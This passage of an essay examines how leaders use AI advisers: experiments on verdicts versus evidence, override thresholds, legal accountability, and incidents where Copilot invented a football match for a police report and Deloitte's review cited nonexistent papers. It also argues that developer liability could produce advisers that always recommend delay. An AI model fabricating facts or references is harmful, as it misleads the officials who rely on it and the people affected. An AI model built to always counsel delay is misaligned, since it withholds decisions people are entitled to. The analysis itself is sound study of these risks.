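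It isn't clear that the recommendations themselves produced the gain. In about a third of the decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the recommendation in only 15 of the 306 decisions. They also did about as well with wrong recommendations as with correct ones. Chance may explain some of this, or the clinicians may have paid closer attention when they expected the system to disagree with them.

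Earlier interviews for the same study show why people under pressure ask for verdicts. One doctor said the response to a screen showing only "medium risk" would be, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Another valued the AI because it would "make me pause". A conflicting recommendation can prompt that pause where a list of findings may not. Several clinicians in the experiment said disagreement had made them reconsider.

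### Biased verdicts and persuasive reasons

The wording of advice matters most when the adviser is flawed. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of presenting a biased model's output to people deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies. Prescriptive advice told them whether to call for medical help or the police, while descriptive advice only flagged a risk of violence. The biased recommendations swayed both clinicians and members of the public. When given only the flags, both groups made unbiased decisions, as people did without AI.

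This is a good reason to withhold the verdict when an adviser may have a hidden leaning. But that leaning can also bias what the adviser flags. The minister would probably find "this laboratory has a poor safety record" hard to ignore, even though it isn't a recommendation.

A natural remedy for a suspect recommendation is to make the adviser give its reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social-purpose projects. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 health projects should advance to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each project, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

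Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a project. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria it led screeners to follow the AI 12 percentage points more often. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Similarly, in the word-puzzle study, the recommendation with an explanation lowered thresholds the most.

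Following advice more often is fine if the advice is good. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version of the study, Lane and colleagues report that both AI formats outperformed screening by people alone, but that adding rationales did not improve quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because screeners rejected more projects that an independent expert panel wanted to keep.

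The panel's opinion doesn't prove that those projects would have succeeded, and the change between versions suggests that the result depends somewhat on the analysis. But no version found that the rationales improved decisions.

A language model writes its rationale as it writes its recommendation, by producing plausible text, so the rationale may not describe what led to the recommendation. The effect was also strongest on questions of opinion, where a screener has the least to check the rationale against. Whether three weeks is a small sacrifice is such a question on the minister's page. If the adviser adds two well-written sentences arguing that it is, she can't check them with a phone call, as she can check the log with the testers.

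Screeners who clicked around more when the AI recommended failing a project on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they saw a rationale. They may have been checking the reasons, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

### Asking for the leader's answer first

Delaying the verdict is meant to make the leader think first while keeping the benefit of a second opinion. Miller regards this as only a small improvement, since Bluster merely pauses before speaking. The best evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed results from 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

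Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click before seeing it, which was meant to make them think. The researchers pooled these three designs and found no significant differences among them, so the results don't isolate the effect of answering first.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
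| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Holding the suggestion back made people less likely to follow a bad one, but it didn't make them more accurate overall, so they must have been less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Even with the suggestion held back, they did far worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

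The ratings don't clearly show that participants liked the held-back designs less, although these designs have a reputation for being unpopular and Miller calls them the ones participants liked least. On a five-point scale, people gave an average of 3.62 for wanting to use the held-back designs often and 3.78 for the immediate ones. That difference could be chance, as could the small difference in trust. They did find the held-back designs more complex. People who liked or trusted their system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a leader's satisfaction with an adviser is a poor guide to how well she is using it.

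Experts who answer first may pay too little attention to the AI's advice afterwards. Le and colleagues describe two studies in which radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In terms of the override arithmetic, delaying the verdict may lead the minister to reject a larger share of both bad and good advice.

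Delaying the recommendation may also slow the decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people chose medication under time pressure. They answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision.

The trial *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) finished in 2026, but its registration, last updated on 6 November, contains no results. It recruited 102 people, about half the number planned, who had at least a year's formal responsibility for leading others. Participants valued a warehouse, judged a job candidate's test result and decided what to do about a failing AI project.

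In the last case, the AI gives deliberately bad advice. A company has spent $90 million on a language model, a rival has launched a better and cheaper one, and forecasts show that a full launch would lose money. The AI recommends spending another $10 million on the launch to protect the investment. Half the leaders have received good advice on the first two cases, and the trial tests whether this makes them more likely to follow the bad advice on the third.

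The trial won't show whether delaying a verdict helps, though, because no group in it sees the verdict before answering.

### When good advice ends the search

The experiments gave people nearly everything they needed on one screen. The minister can also look for more information, and a verdict may affect whether she does. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that accurate advice can lead to worse decisions for this reason, even when the person receiving it reasons without error.

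In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Out of 100 patients, 10 have a severe illness, and treating them is worth 3 points each. Another 30 have a mild illness, and treating them is worth 1 point each. Treatment would harm the other 60, at a loss of 3 points each. The doctor can run tests, but they take effort. An AI then becomes available that identifies the severe cases perfectly.

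| Per 100 patients | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the treatment decisions | 36.4 | 30.0 |
| Cost of the doctor's tests | 24.4 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 12.0 | 30.0 |

With the AI, the doctor treats the 10 severe cases and earns 30 points. Only a third of the other 90 patients would benefit from treatment, and only a little, so the doctor decides more tests aren't worth the effort and treats none of them. Without the AI, the doctor tests everybody because any patient might be a severe case, and those tests also find some of the mild ones. The advice makes the doctor better off by saving effort, but it lowers the value of the treatment decisions by 17.6%.

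If the doctor has to make the effort but the patients live with the result, the doctor has no reason to object. The minister is in a similar position, since she saves an evening of phone calls while the public bears most of the risk.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice of this kind never lowers the value of a decision when there are only two possible states of the world. The minister would therefore be safe from this harm if the only possible explanations were that the log was badly configured or that it was a target for evasion. But there may be a third explanation, such as an instruction that someone at the laboratory left in the model by mistake. If the adviser correctly ruled out evasion at three o'clock, that might stop her from asking the question that would have uncovered that instruction.

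Making advice more informative doesn't always help, either. Whenever harmful advice of this kind is possible, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative so that decisions get worse before they get better. Decisions get worse at first because people stop searching before the advice is good enough to replace their search.

The model has not been tested on people, and its example uses numbers chosen to show that the harm is possible. In another example, about sorting cases by urgency, decisions lose only about 0.6% of their value. But under the model, delaying the verdict could have a benefit that the experiments on meals couldn't show. If the minister makes her enquiries before she opens the recommendation, it can't discourage her from making them. This works only if knowing that a recommendation is coming doesn't make her less thorough.

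Chen and colleagues recommend tracking what people check after they receive advice, as well as what they decide. The minister's office could do that easily. If calls to the testers drop by half in the month after the adviser arrives, someone should look at what the office used to learn from them.

### What the extra time buys

In the word puzzles, people took 19.6 seconds (68%) longer per decision with evidence alone than with a recommendation. That would add 26 minutes over 80 papers a night, though real papers take longer to read than word puzzles. If the 68% increase applied to 80 papers that need three minutes each, four hours of work would become nearly seven. For a single important decision, the same increase would turn ten minutes into 17, and the minister has time for that even this afternoon.

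The evidence on decision time is also mixed. In the income study, showing people evidence added about 15 seconds to a 41-second decision. The house-price and trauma studies found no difference, but the trauma clinicians had a countdown clock, which left little room for one.

Nobody has shown that the extra seconds dependably improve accuracy. They may make the threshold steadier and limit the harm from a bad adviser, and these benefits matter most when the adviser is unproven.

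An adviser could help the minister tell which papers deserve the time. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues ran an experiment with about 300 chess players, from amateurs to titled masters. At critical moments, an AI either showed the player the best move or said only that the moment was important. Both kinds of help improved the player's next move, and showing the move improved it more. But players who had been shown the move played worse afterwards without help, while those who had received only the alert played better.

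Expert chess players who were told only to concentrate got over 70% of the benefit of being told the move, and weaker players got less. If leaders are similar, an experienced minister might do well with an adviser that marks two papers out of 80 as worth an hour's thought and gives short verdicts on the rest. A new minister might need more guidance. But chess engines are extremely good at identifying the moments that matter, and an AI adviser may not be as good at identifying the important papers.

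None of the studies cited here tested senior leaders making strategic decisions. Their participants solved puzzles, priced houses, swapped ingredients, screened projects and treated simulated patients, usually in a single session. The leaders in Rønning's trial come closest, but they needed only a year's experience supervising other people to take part, and the researcher had fixed the answer to each case in advance. A minister can spend days on a decision, consult people who know more than she does, and argue with her officials about what the question should be. Any of these could matter more than whether the AI gives her a recommendation.

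## Who answers for a verdict that was adopted

Suppose the minister's AI adviser told her to raise no objection, she agreed, and two months later the new model caused a serious incident. Customers who lost money would look for someone to sue, a parliamentary committee would ask her to explain her decision, and reporters would ask whose fault it was. Legal liability, answerability and public blame can fall on three different people. Assigning any of these to the AI adviser would not be useful, because it can't pay damages, resign or reliably explain what produced its recommendation.

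### When an official signs the recommendation

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for important decisions that a machine alone makes about people. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards.

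The safeguards don't apply once a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as Britain has amended it, doesn't define "meaningful". It requires people to consider how far the decision came from profiling, an automated assessment of someone's characteristics, and lets the Secretary of State settle particular kinds of case by regulation.

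The minister's decision would probably fall outside Article 22C even if she had left it entirely to the machine, because it concerns a company's product, not personal data. The word "meaningful" matters more to a benefits claimant whose caseworker accepts every recommendation within ten seconds. If a ten-second review counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant gets none of the four safeguards.

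An adopted recommendation therefore comes under ordinary public law, and the public authority remains legally responsible for it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies on AI has to find out whether it is reliable. The argument starts from a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep the schools, which meant selecting pupils before the autumn. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish the schools.

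The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock asked whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

This duty to inquire is fairly undemanding. In a later case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court said it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to look into. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. But the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information, and ministers often have very wide discretion.

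Huq argues that when an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, the reliability of the system that produced it may become central to whether the decision was rational. The authority would then have to inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case, and the more it relied on the recommendation, the more it would have to inquire. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the existing test is strict enough for this, and suggests that courts could review some AI-assisted decisions more closely. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because what an official needs to know already depends on the circumstances.

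Huq's argument is persuasive, but it has an awkward consequence for decisions about AI policy. Nobody knows whether the minister's adviser is reliable at deciding when to delay a model. That uncertainty might be acceptable if she treated the recommendation as one consideration among several, but it would be much harder to defend if the recommendation were her only reason.

It is also uncertain whether a court would review her decision, since she is only making a request and cannot block the release. If she had the power to order delays and used it badly, the court's usual remedy would be to quash the order. She would not normally pay anything herself.

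### When a score counts as the decision

European judges have drawn the line between advice and decision differently. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA sells to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency that could would say it had decided nothing. By contrast, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions from London's local government innovation office, describes profiling as strictly the stage before a decision. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they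 may take it into account.

Applied to leaders, the SCHUFA test would depend on how strongly a minister relies on her adviser, regardless of who signs. How often she agrees with the adviser is a rough measure of that reliance. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 80% of the time and the minister 70%. They would agree on 62% of yes-or-no decisions if their mistakes were independent, and on about 80% if their mistakes overlapped heavily. So a minister who adopts 99% of recommendations is probably not judging most of them separately. She may have good reasons to defer, but the adviser is in effect making those decisions.

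The EU's AI Act instead tries to make human oversight real. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, so a system that advises on AI policy would probably not be on it.

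Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once they apply, Article 14 will ensure that an overseer can reject a recommendation, but not that she rejects the right ones, and the experiments on human overrides suggest that many people don't.

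### Can a board rely on a machine?

Company directors, unlike ministers, have a statute that protects them when they trust an expert. Under Section 141(e) of the corporate law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on certain advice. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) sets out the full wording. The advice can come from the company's officers, employees or committees, or from "any other person" if the director reasonably believes that the subject is within that person's expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

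The best-known case on the limits of this protection is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of Trans Union, told his board for the first time that he had found a buyer, and the directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting. As *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* recounts, they relied solely on his description of the deal, and the court held them personally liable for gross negligence. Section 141(e) didn't protect them, because the court required their reliance to be in good faith and not blind.

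Whether an AI adviser can count as an expert under section 141(e) is disputed. One argument, published on Mondaq, is that it can't, because an AI system isn't a "person" who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility. On that view, a board would have to rely on the people who use the AI and check its work.

That reading would be easy to satisfy on paper. A finance director could copy the AI's recommendation into a memo, sign it and present it to the board, which would then have a report from an officer. But if the finance director hadn't checked the recommendation, the board would be in much the same position as Trans Union's directors, who relied on a man poorly informed about the deal. The signature would help the directors only if they had reason to think the finance director had done some work before signing.

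The word "competence" may matter more than the word "person". Even if a court accepted an AI system as an expert, directors would still need grounds to believe that the subject was within its expertise. They could point to good evidence that it can forecast next quarter's sales, but would find much less evidence that it can judge whether to sell the company.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a related duty, which Delaware lawyers call Caremark after a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system that alerts them to serious problems. On this account, they must have a machine-learning model validated and supervised, but they don't need to understand its inner workings. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) lists what that usually takes: a manager clearly responsible for the system, regular reports to the board,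 periodic reviews of the system's limits, and a way to report problems with it.

All this is informed prediction. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) noted in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI risk.

Directors are also less likely to owe damages than *Van Gorkom* suggests. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care. The price of directors' insurance rose sharply afterwards, and Delaware let companies use their charters to exempt directors from such damages, which is now standard. A director who carelessly adopts an AI's verdict will probably not pay damages unless a court finds something worse than carelessness.

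### The football match that never took place

A British police force provided the clearest public example so far of what happens when AI errors get into official advice. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police had to plan for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. They told the city council's safety advisory group, which brings together the police and other bodies, that they would prefer no away fans. The group agreed on 16 October, and Maccabi's supporters could not attend.

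On 24 October, the group met again to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report. The report described Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham in November 2023, but Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, had made that match up.

The fictitious match was one of eight inaccuracies that the chief inspector of constabulary listed in January. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, also found that the police had greatly overstated what Maccabi fans did at a match in Amsterdam in 2024. In their report, the police accused the fans of throwing members of the public into the river. Dutch police said that one person had gone into a canal, and that this was a Maccabi supporter, apparently put there by a pro-Palestinian group.

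Not every error came from the AI. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but the Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and remembered mentioning 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

It is hard to say how much the AI contributed to the ban. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) attributes the ban to the false information, but the invented match first appeared eight days after the group had decided. However, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Cooke noted that the oral briefing on 16 October left these claims out, though they would have been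 in the commanders' minds.

Cooke blamed confirmation bias. As the home secretary told MPs, the force looked only for evidence that supported the ban it wanted (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It spoke to the Dutch police but not to forces in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully. A chatbot is risky for people thinking this way because it can supply supporting details as fast as they ask for them.

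In this case humans reached the verdict using evidence the AI supplied. An evidence-only format would not have helped the safety group, because the evidence itself was wrong. The group could have checked it, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police enough, but Cooke thought the force's emphatic presentation had left the group little choice.

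The chief constable, Craig Guildford, lost his job. He had twice told MPs that the force hadn't used AI for the claim about the West Ham match, and then had to correct himself. The Committee accepted that he hadn't misled it on purpose, since nobody had told him AI was used, but found "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. Fox explains that she had no power to dismiss him, and she announced plans to change that.

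Guildford retired in January 2026. Paul reports in *West Midlands Police chief allowed to retire with full pension* that he left with a full pension. The force's accounts also show a £57,800 payment for loss of office. In *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, Wood (2026) quotes the police commissioner's office as saying that the payment was only the notice pay and leave his contract guaranteed.

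In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has made no findings yet, and the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

The council was legally responsible for the decision because it issued the ground's safety certificate. Its safety group drew criticism, and the Cabinet Office began reviewing the guidance for such groups. The investigation covers only police officers and staff, not the council or Microsoft. The decision harmed the supporters who missed the match and the local Jewish residents whom the police had failed to consult in time, though neither group had any part in it.

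### A refund for false references

Australia's federal employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte used AI to help produce the review, which CFO Dive reports cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

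The department, DEWR, learned of the errors when a journalist asked about them. Correspondence it published shows that an academic who studies welfare had noticed them and told the journalist. The Australian Greens say in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* that the finance department also learned of them from the media.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following its review and oversight processes but did not name anyone who had skipped them.

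The department maintained that the review was sound in substance and that its recommendations hadn't changed. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on an undisclosed and non-expert method. Both could be partly right, because a recommendation can be good even if its references are false, but false references are a reason to doubt that anyone checked the rest.

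In both countries, people were caught out by errors that anyone could look up: a match missing from the fixture list and a quotation missing from a judgment. If the police had listed only real matches and Deloitte had cited only real papers, but both had still given bad advice, there would probably have been no refund or resignation. Today's AI systems can check their references far better than these cases suggest. If they do, such errors will become rarer, and leaders will lose one of the few warnings they now get that nobody has read the advice carefully.

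### Responsibility without control

Philosophers worried about such cases long before ministers used chatbots. *The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. When a machine learns from experience, neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to hold either of them responsible. Matthias concludes that society has to stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

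The argument is strongest for a machine that acts alone. An AI adviser only makes recommendations, and a person always has to approve them. A minister can't predict what it will recommend, but she can't predict what her officials will recommend either, and nobody thinks that excuses her. She can also read the recommendation before she adopts it, whereas the operator of a driverless car can't review the car's next turn before the car makes it.

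She may lack the knowledge to judge the recommendation. If she has no way to tell that "the risk falls from 2% to 1%" is wrong, blaming her for believing it seems harsh. But answerability doesn't depend on blame, so she can owe Parliament an account of why she trusted that figure even if trusting it was reasonable. Matthias identified a gap in who deserves blame, and a government can still require somebody to explain the decision.

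Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described the opposite danger, that too much blame falls on the nearest human. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand in such conditions, lost control. Public discussion focused far more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

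A minister is unlikely to be a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little control over, because she has authority, staff and the power to ask for more time. A caseworker who has to approve 80 recommendations in a morning is much more likely to be one. If the caseworker's employer calls this "human oversight", it has someone to blame for errors, even though the caseworker has little time to check for them.

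The police staff member under investigation falls somewhere in between. Looking up a football match takes a minute, so this person could have checked the AI's answer. But the report also went through more senior people. Cooke found that some of its material had bypassed the force's own intelligence unit, and that the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. If the inquiry penalized only the person who typed the search, Elish's description would fit rather well.

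### When being wrong alone costs more

How people assign blame afterwards also affects what leaders decide. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who faces an extra penalty for mistakes made by going against a recommendation. The penalty might be an audit, a bad headline, or just the feeling of having ignored good advice.

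If the minister counts letting a faulty model through as 3 points of harm and a needless delay as 1, she should ask for a delay whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. This is the same calculation used for the earlier thresholds.

Now add the penalties. If she overrules advice to delay and the model proves faulty, she personally suffers another 3 points. If she asks for a delay against advice and the model proves harmless, she suffers another 1 point. Her threshold then depends on what the adviser said:

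| Adviser's verdict | Her threshold for asking for a delay |
|---|---|
| Ask for a delay | 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 3) = 14% |
| Raise no objection | (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 3) = 40% |

These thresholds apply to her estimate after she has taken the advice into account. Whenever that estimate is between 14% and 40%, she follows the advice, whichever option it recommends. Suppose the adviser says "delay", but something she heard in confidence lowers her estimate to 20%. The expected loss to the public is 0.6 points (20% of 3) if she raises no objection and 0.8 (80% of 1) if she asks for the delay, so she should raise no objection. But her personal expected loss from raising no objection is 1.2 points (20% of 6), so she asks for the delay, and her private information doesn't affect the decision.

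McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the adviser should recommend an option less often if overruling that recommendation carries a heavier penalty. It could also answer "don't know" when it is least certain, so that the leader knows the case is close and can decide without facing the penalty. Withholding a risk score can help in borderline cases for the same reason, since people may read a high score as a recommendation. An evidence-only page therefore doesn't entirely remove the problem. If the page gives a 30% chance of a fault and she raises no objection, a newspaper could still write that she ignored the warning.

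The penalty is an assumption in the model rather than a measured effect. The bail judges who followed recommendations to detain more closely just before an election provide some indirect support for it. But people can also be penalised for following an AI's advice. In Lehner and Yeo's hospital example, fear of blame for the AI's mistakes was a reason not to use it. A minister might have to answer to her department if she ignores the system and to the public if she follows it.

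A department can easily reduce its own part of the penalty a leader faces for overruling an AI adviser by asking her for a written reason of the same length whether she overrules the adviser or agrees with it.

### Answering for the choice to rely

One proposal would avoid both the gap and the crumple zone by making a leader answer for the choice to rely on an AI adviser for certain questions and with certain checks, rather than for each verdict that followed. The law already seems to be moving in a similar direction. Huq would have courts ask whether officials looked into the system's reliability, and according to Oxford Law Blogs, Delaware courts ask whether directors made a genuine effort to supervise what they rely on.

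The proposal makes good sense for routine decisions. Suppose a minister adopts 80 recommendations in a night from an adviser that is right 80% of the time. About 16 will be wrong, compared with about 24 if she would have been right 70% of the time on her own. Asking her to justify each of the 16 mistakes would be unfair and would reveal little, but she can justify trusting the adviser, because it prevented about eight mistakes. She would also have no reason to follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong just to protect herself.

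But that answer depends on somebody having measured the 80%, which nobody can do for verdicts on AI policy. In those cases, the proposal would excuse her from defending the individual decision when she is least able to defend the general one. She should have to explain the verdict itself in her own words.

She should also have to do so for a decision with major consequences, however good the adviser's record is. People harmed by a disaster are entitled to hear why the government allowed this release, and "We chose a good system" isn't an explanation. The adviser's record can never justify its value judgments, so she has to be able to say whether she shares them.

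The Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot at West Midlands Police was unauthorised and that nobody had at first told the chief constable about it. Under a narrow version of the proposal, he would have had nothing to answer for, because he never chose to rely on it. A workable version has to make leaders responsible for knowing where their organisation uses AI, including uses they haven't approved.

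Explaining an adopted verdict would also need records that most organisations don't keep. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Jankov and Piernot point out that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies tend to log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the settings used. Providers also update their models, so the system that gave the advice in spring may no longer exist when a committee asks about it in autumn.

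For the minister's adviser, the records might look like this:

| What people will ask | What the department would need to keep |
|---|---|
| Why did you use this adviser for this kind of question? | Results of tests on similar questions, and the date of the next review |
| Which system gave the advice? | Model version, settings, full prompt and retrieved documents |
| What did it tell you? | The unedited recommendation, with its probabilities |
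| What did you add? | The minister's value weights, the checks her staff made, and a line on why she agreed or didn't |
| Has it been right before? | The outcome of every forecast that people could check |

Software can save nearly all of this automatically. The minister would only have to write the line about her reasons, and on a night with 80 papers she might write it only for the few that matter. Officials may resist, since people can request complete records under freedom of information law, and such records are embarrassing when something goes wrong.

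Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) suggests that courts might view a claimant's evidence generously when a professional should have recorded why an AI's output seemed reliable but didn't. It draws on a 2010 case in which a shipping company had failed to measure the noise on its ships, which made it hard to prove what had damaged a seaman's hearing. The English Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach of duty has made something hard to prove. The article's suggestion concerns private claims for damages, and no court appears to have applied it to AI yet.

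Good records also depend on people. The police officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away, so nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch said. A conversation with a chatbot would have left a better record.

### What developers owe

The company that built the adviser hardly appears in most of these cases. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and money and are badly placed to spot risks. The Committee wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it.

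In English law, it isn't clear whether a chatbot's provider owes users a duty of care when the chatbot carelessly gives them false information. Wong, a barrister, thinks the principles that apply to human advisers suggest it does, but finds almost no legal authority on the question. The nearest case is from Canada, where in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal decided a claim by a passenger who had relied on Air Canada's chatbot for the rules on bereavement fares, which it got wrong. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Air Canada was the company using the chatbot, however, so the case gives little guidance on what duty a developer would owe.

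Under the Committee's principle, who is responsible depends on the kind of failure. The developer is best placed to test the adviser on thousands of questions and to notice when a new version behaves differently. It therefore seems fair to expect developers to publish accuracy figures for each kind of question, warn users before changing the model, and keep old versions available so that investigators can rerun them. If a developer knew of a serious flaw and didn't disclose it, there is a strong case for holding it liable.

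The minister's office is better placed than the developer to know how it uses the advice. A developer can't stop her from adopting a recommendation her staff never read, or from asking a general-purpose chatbot a question nobody has tested it on. It also can't be obliged to give her the right view of what three weeks are worth.

Making developers pay for every bad outcome would encourage them to build overly cautious advisers. If a developer is liable when its adviser recommends raising no objection and the model turns out to be faulty, but not when the adviser recommends a needless delay, the developer's cheapest option is an adviser that always recommends delay. The minister would then get advice shaped by the developer's legal costs rather than the public's interests, and she might be unable to tell. Liability for undisclosed flaws and missing records would create less of this pressure,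 because the developer could avoid liability by testing and disclosing, whatever the adviser recommended.
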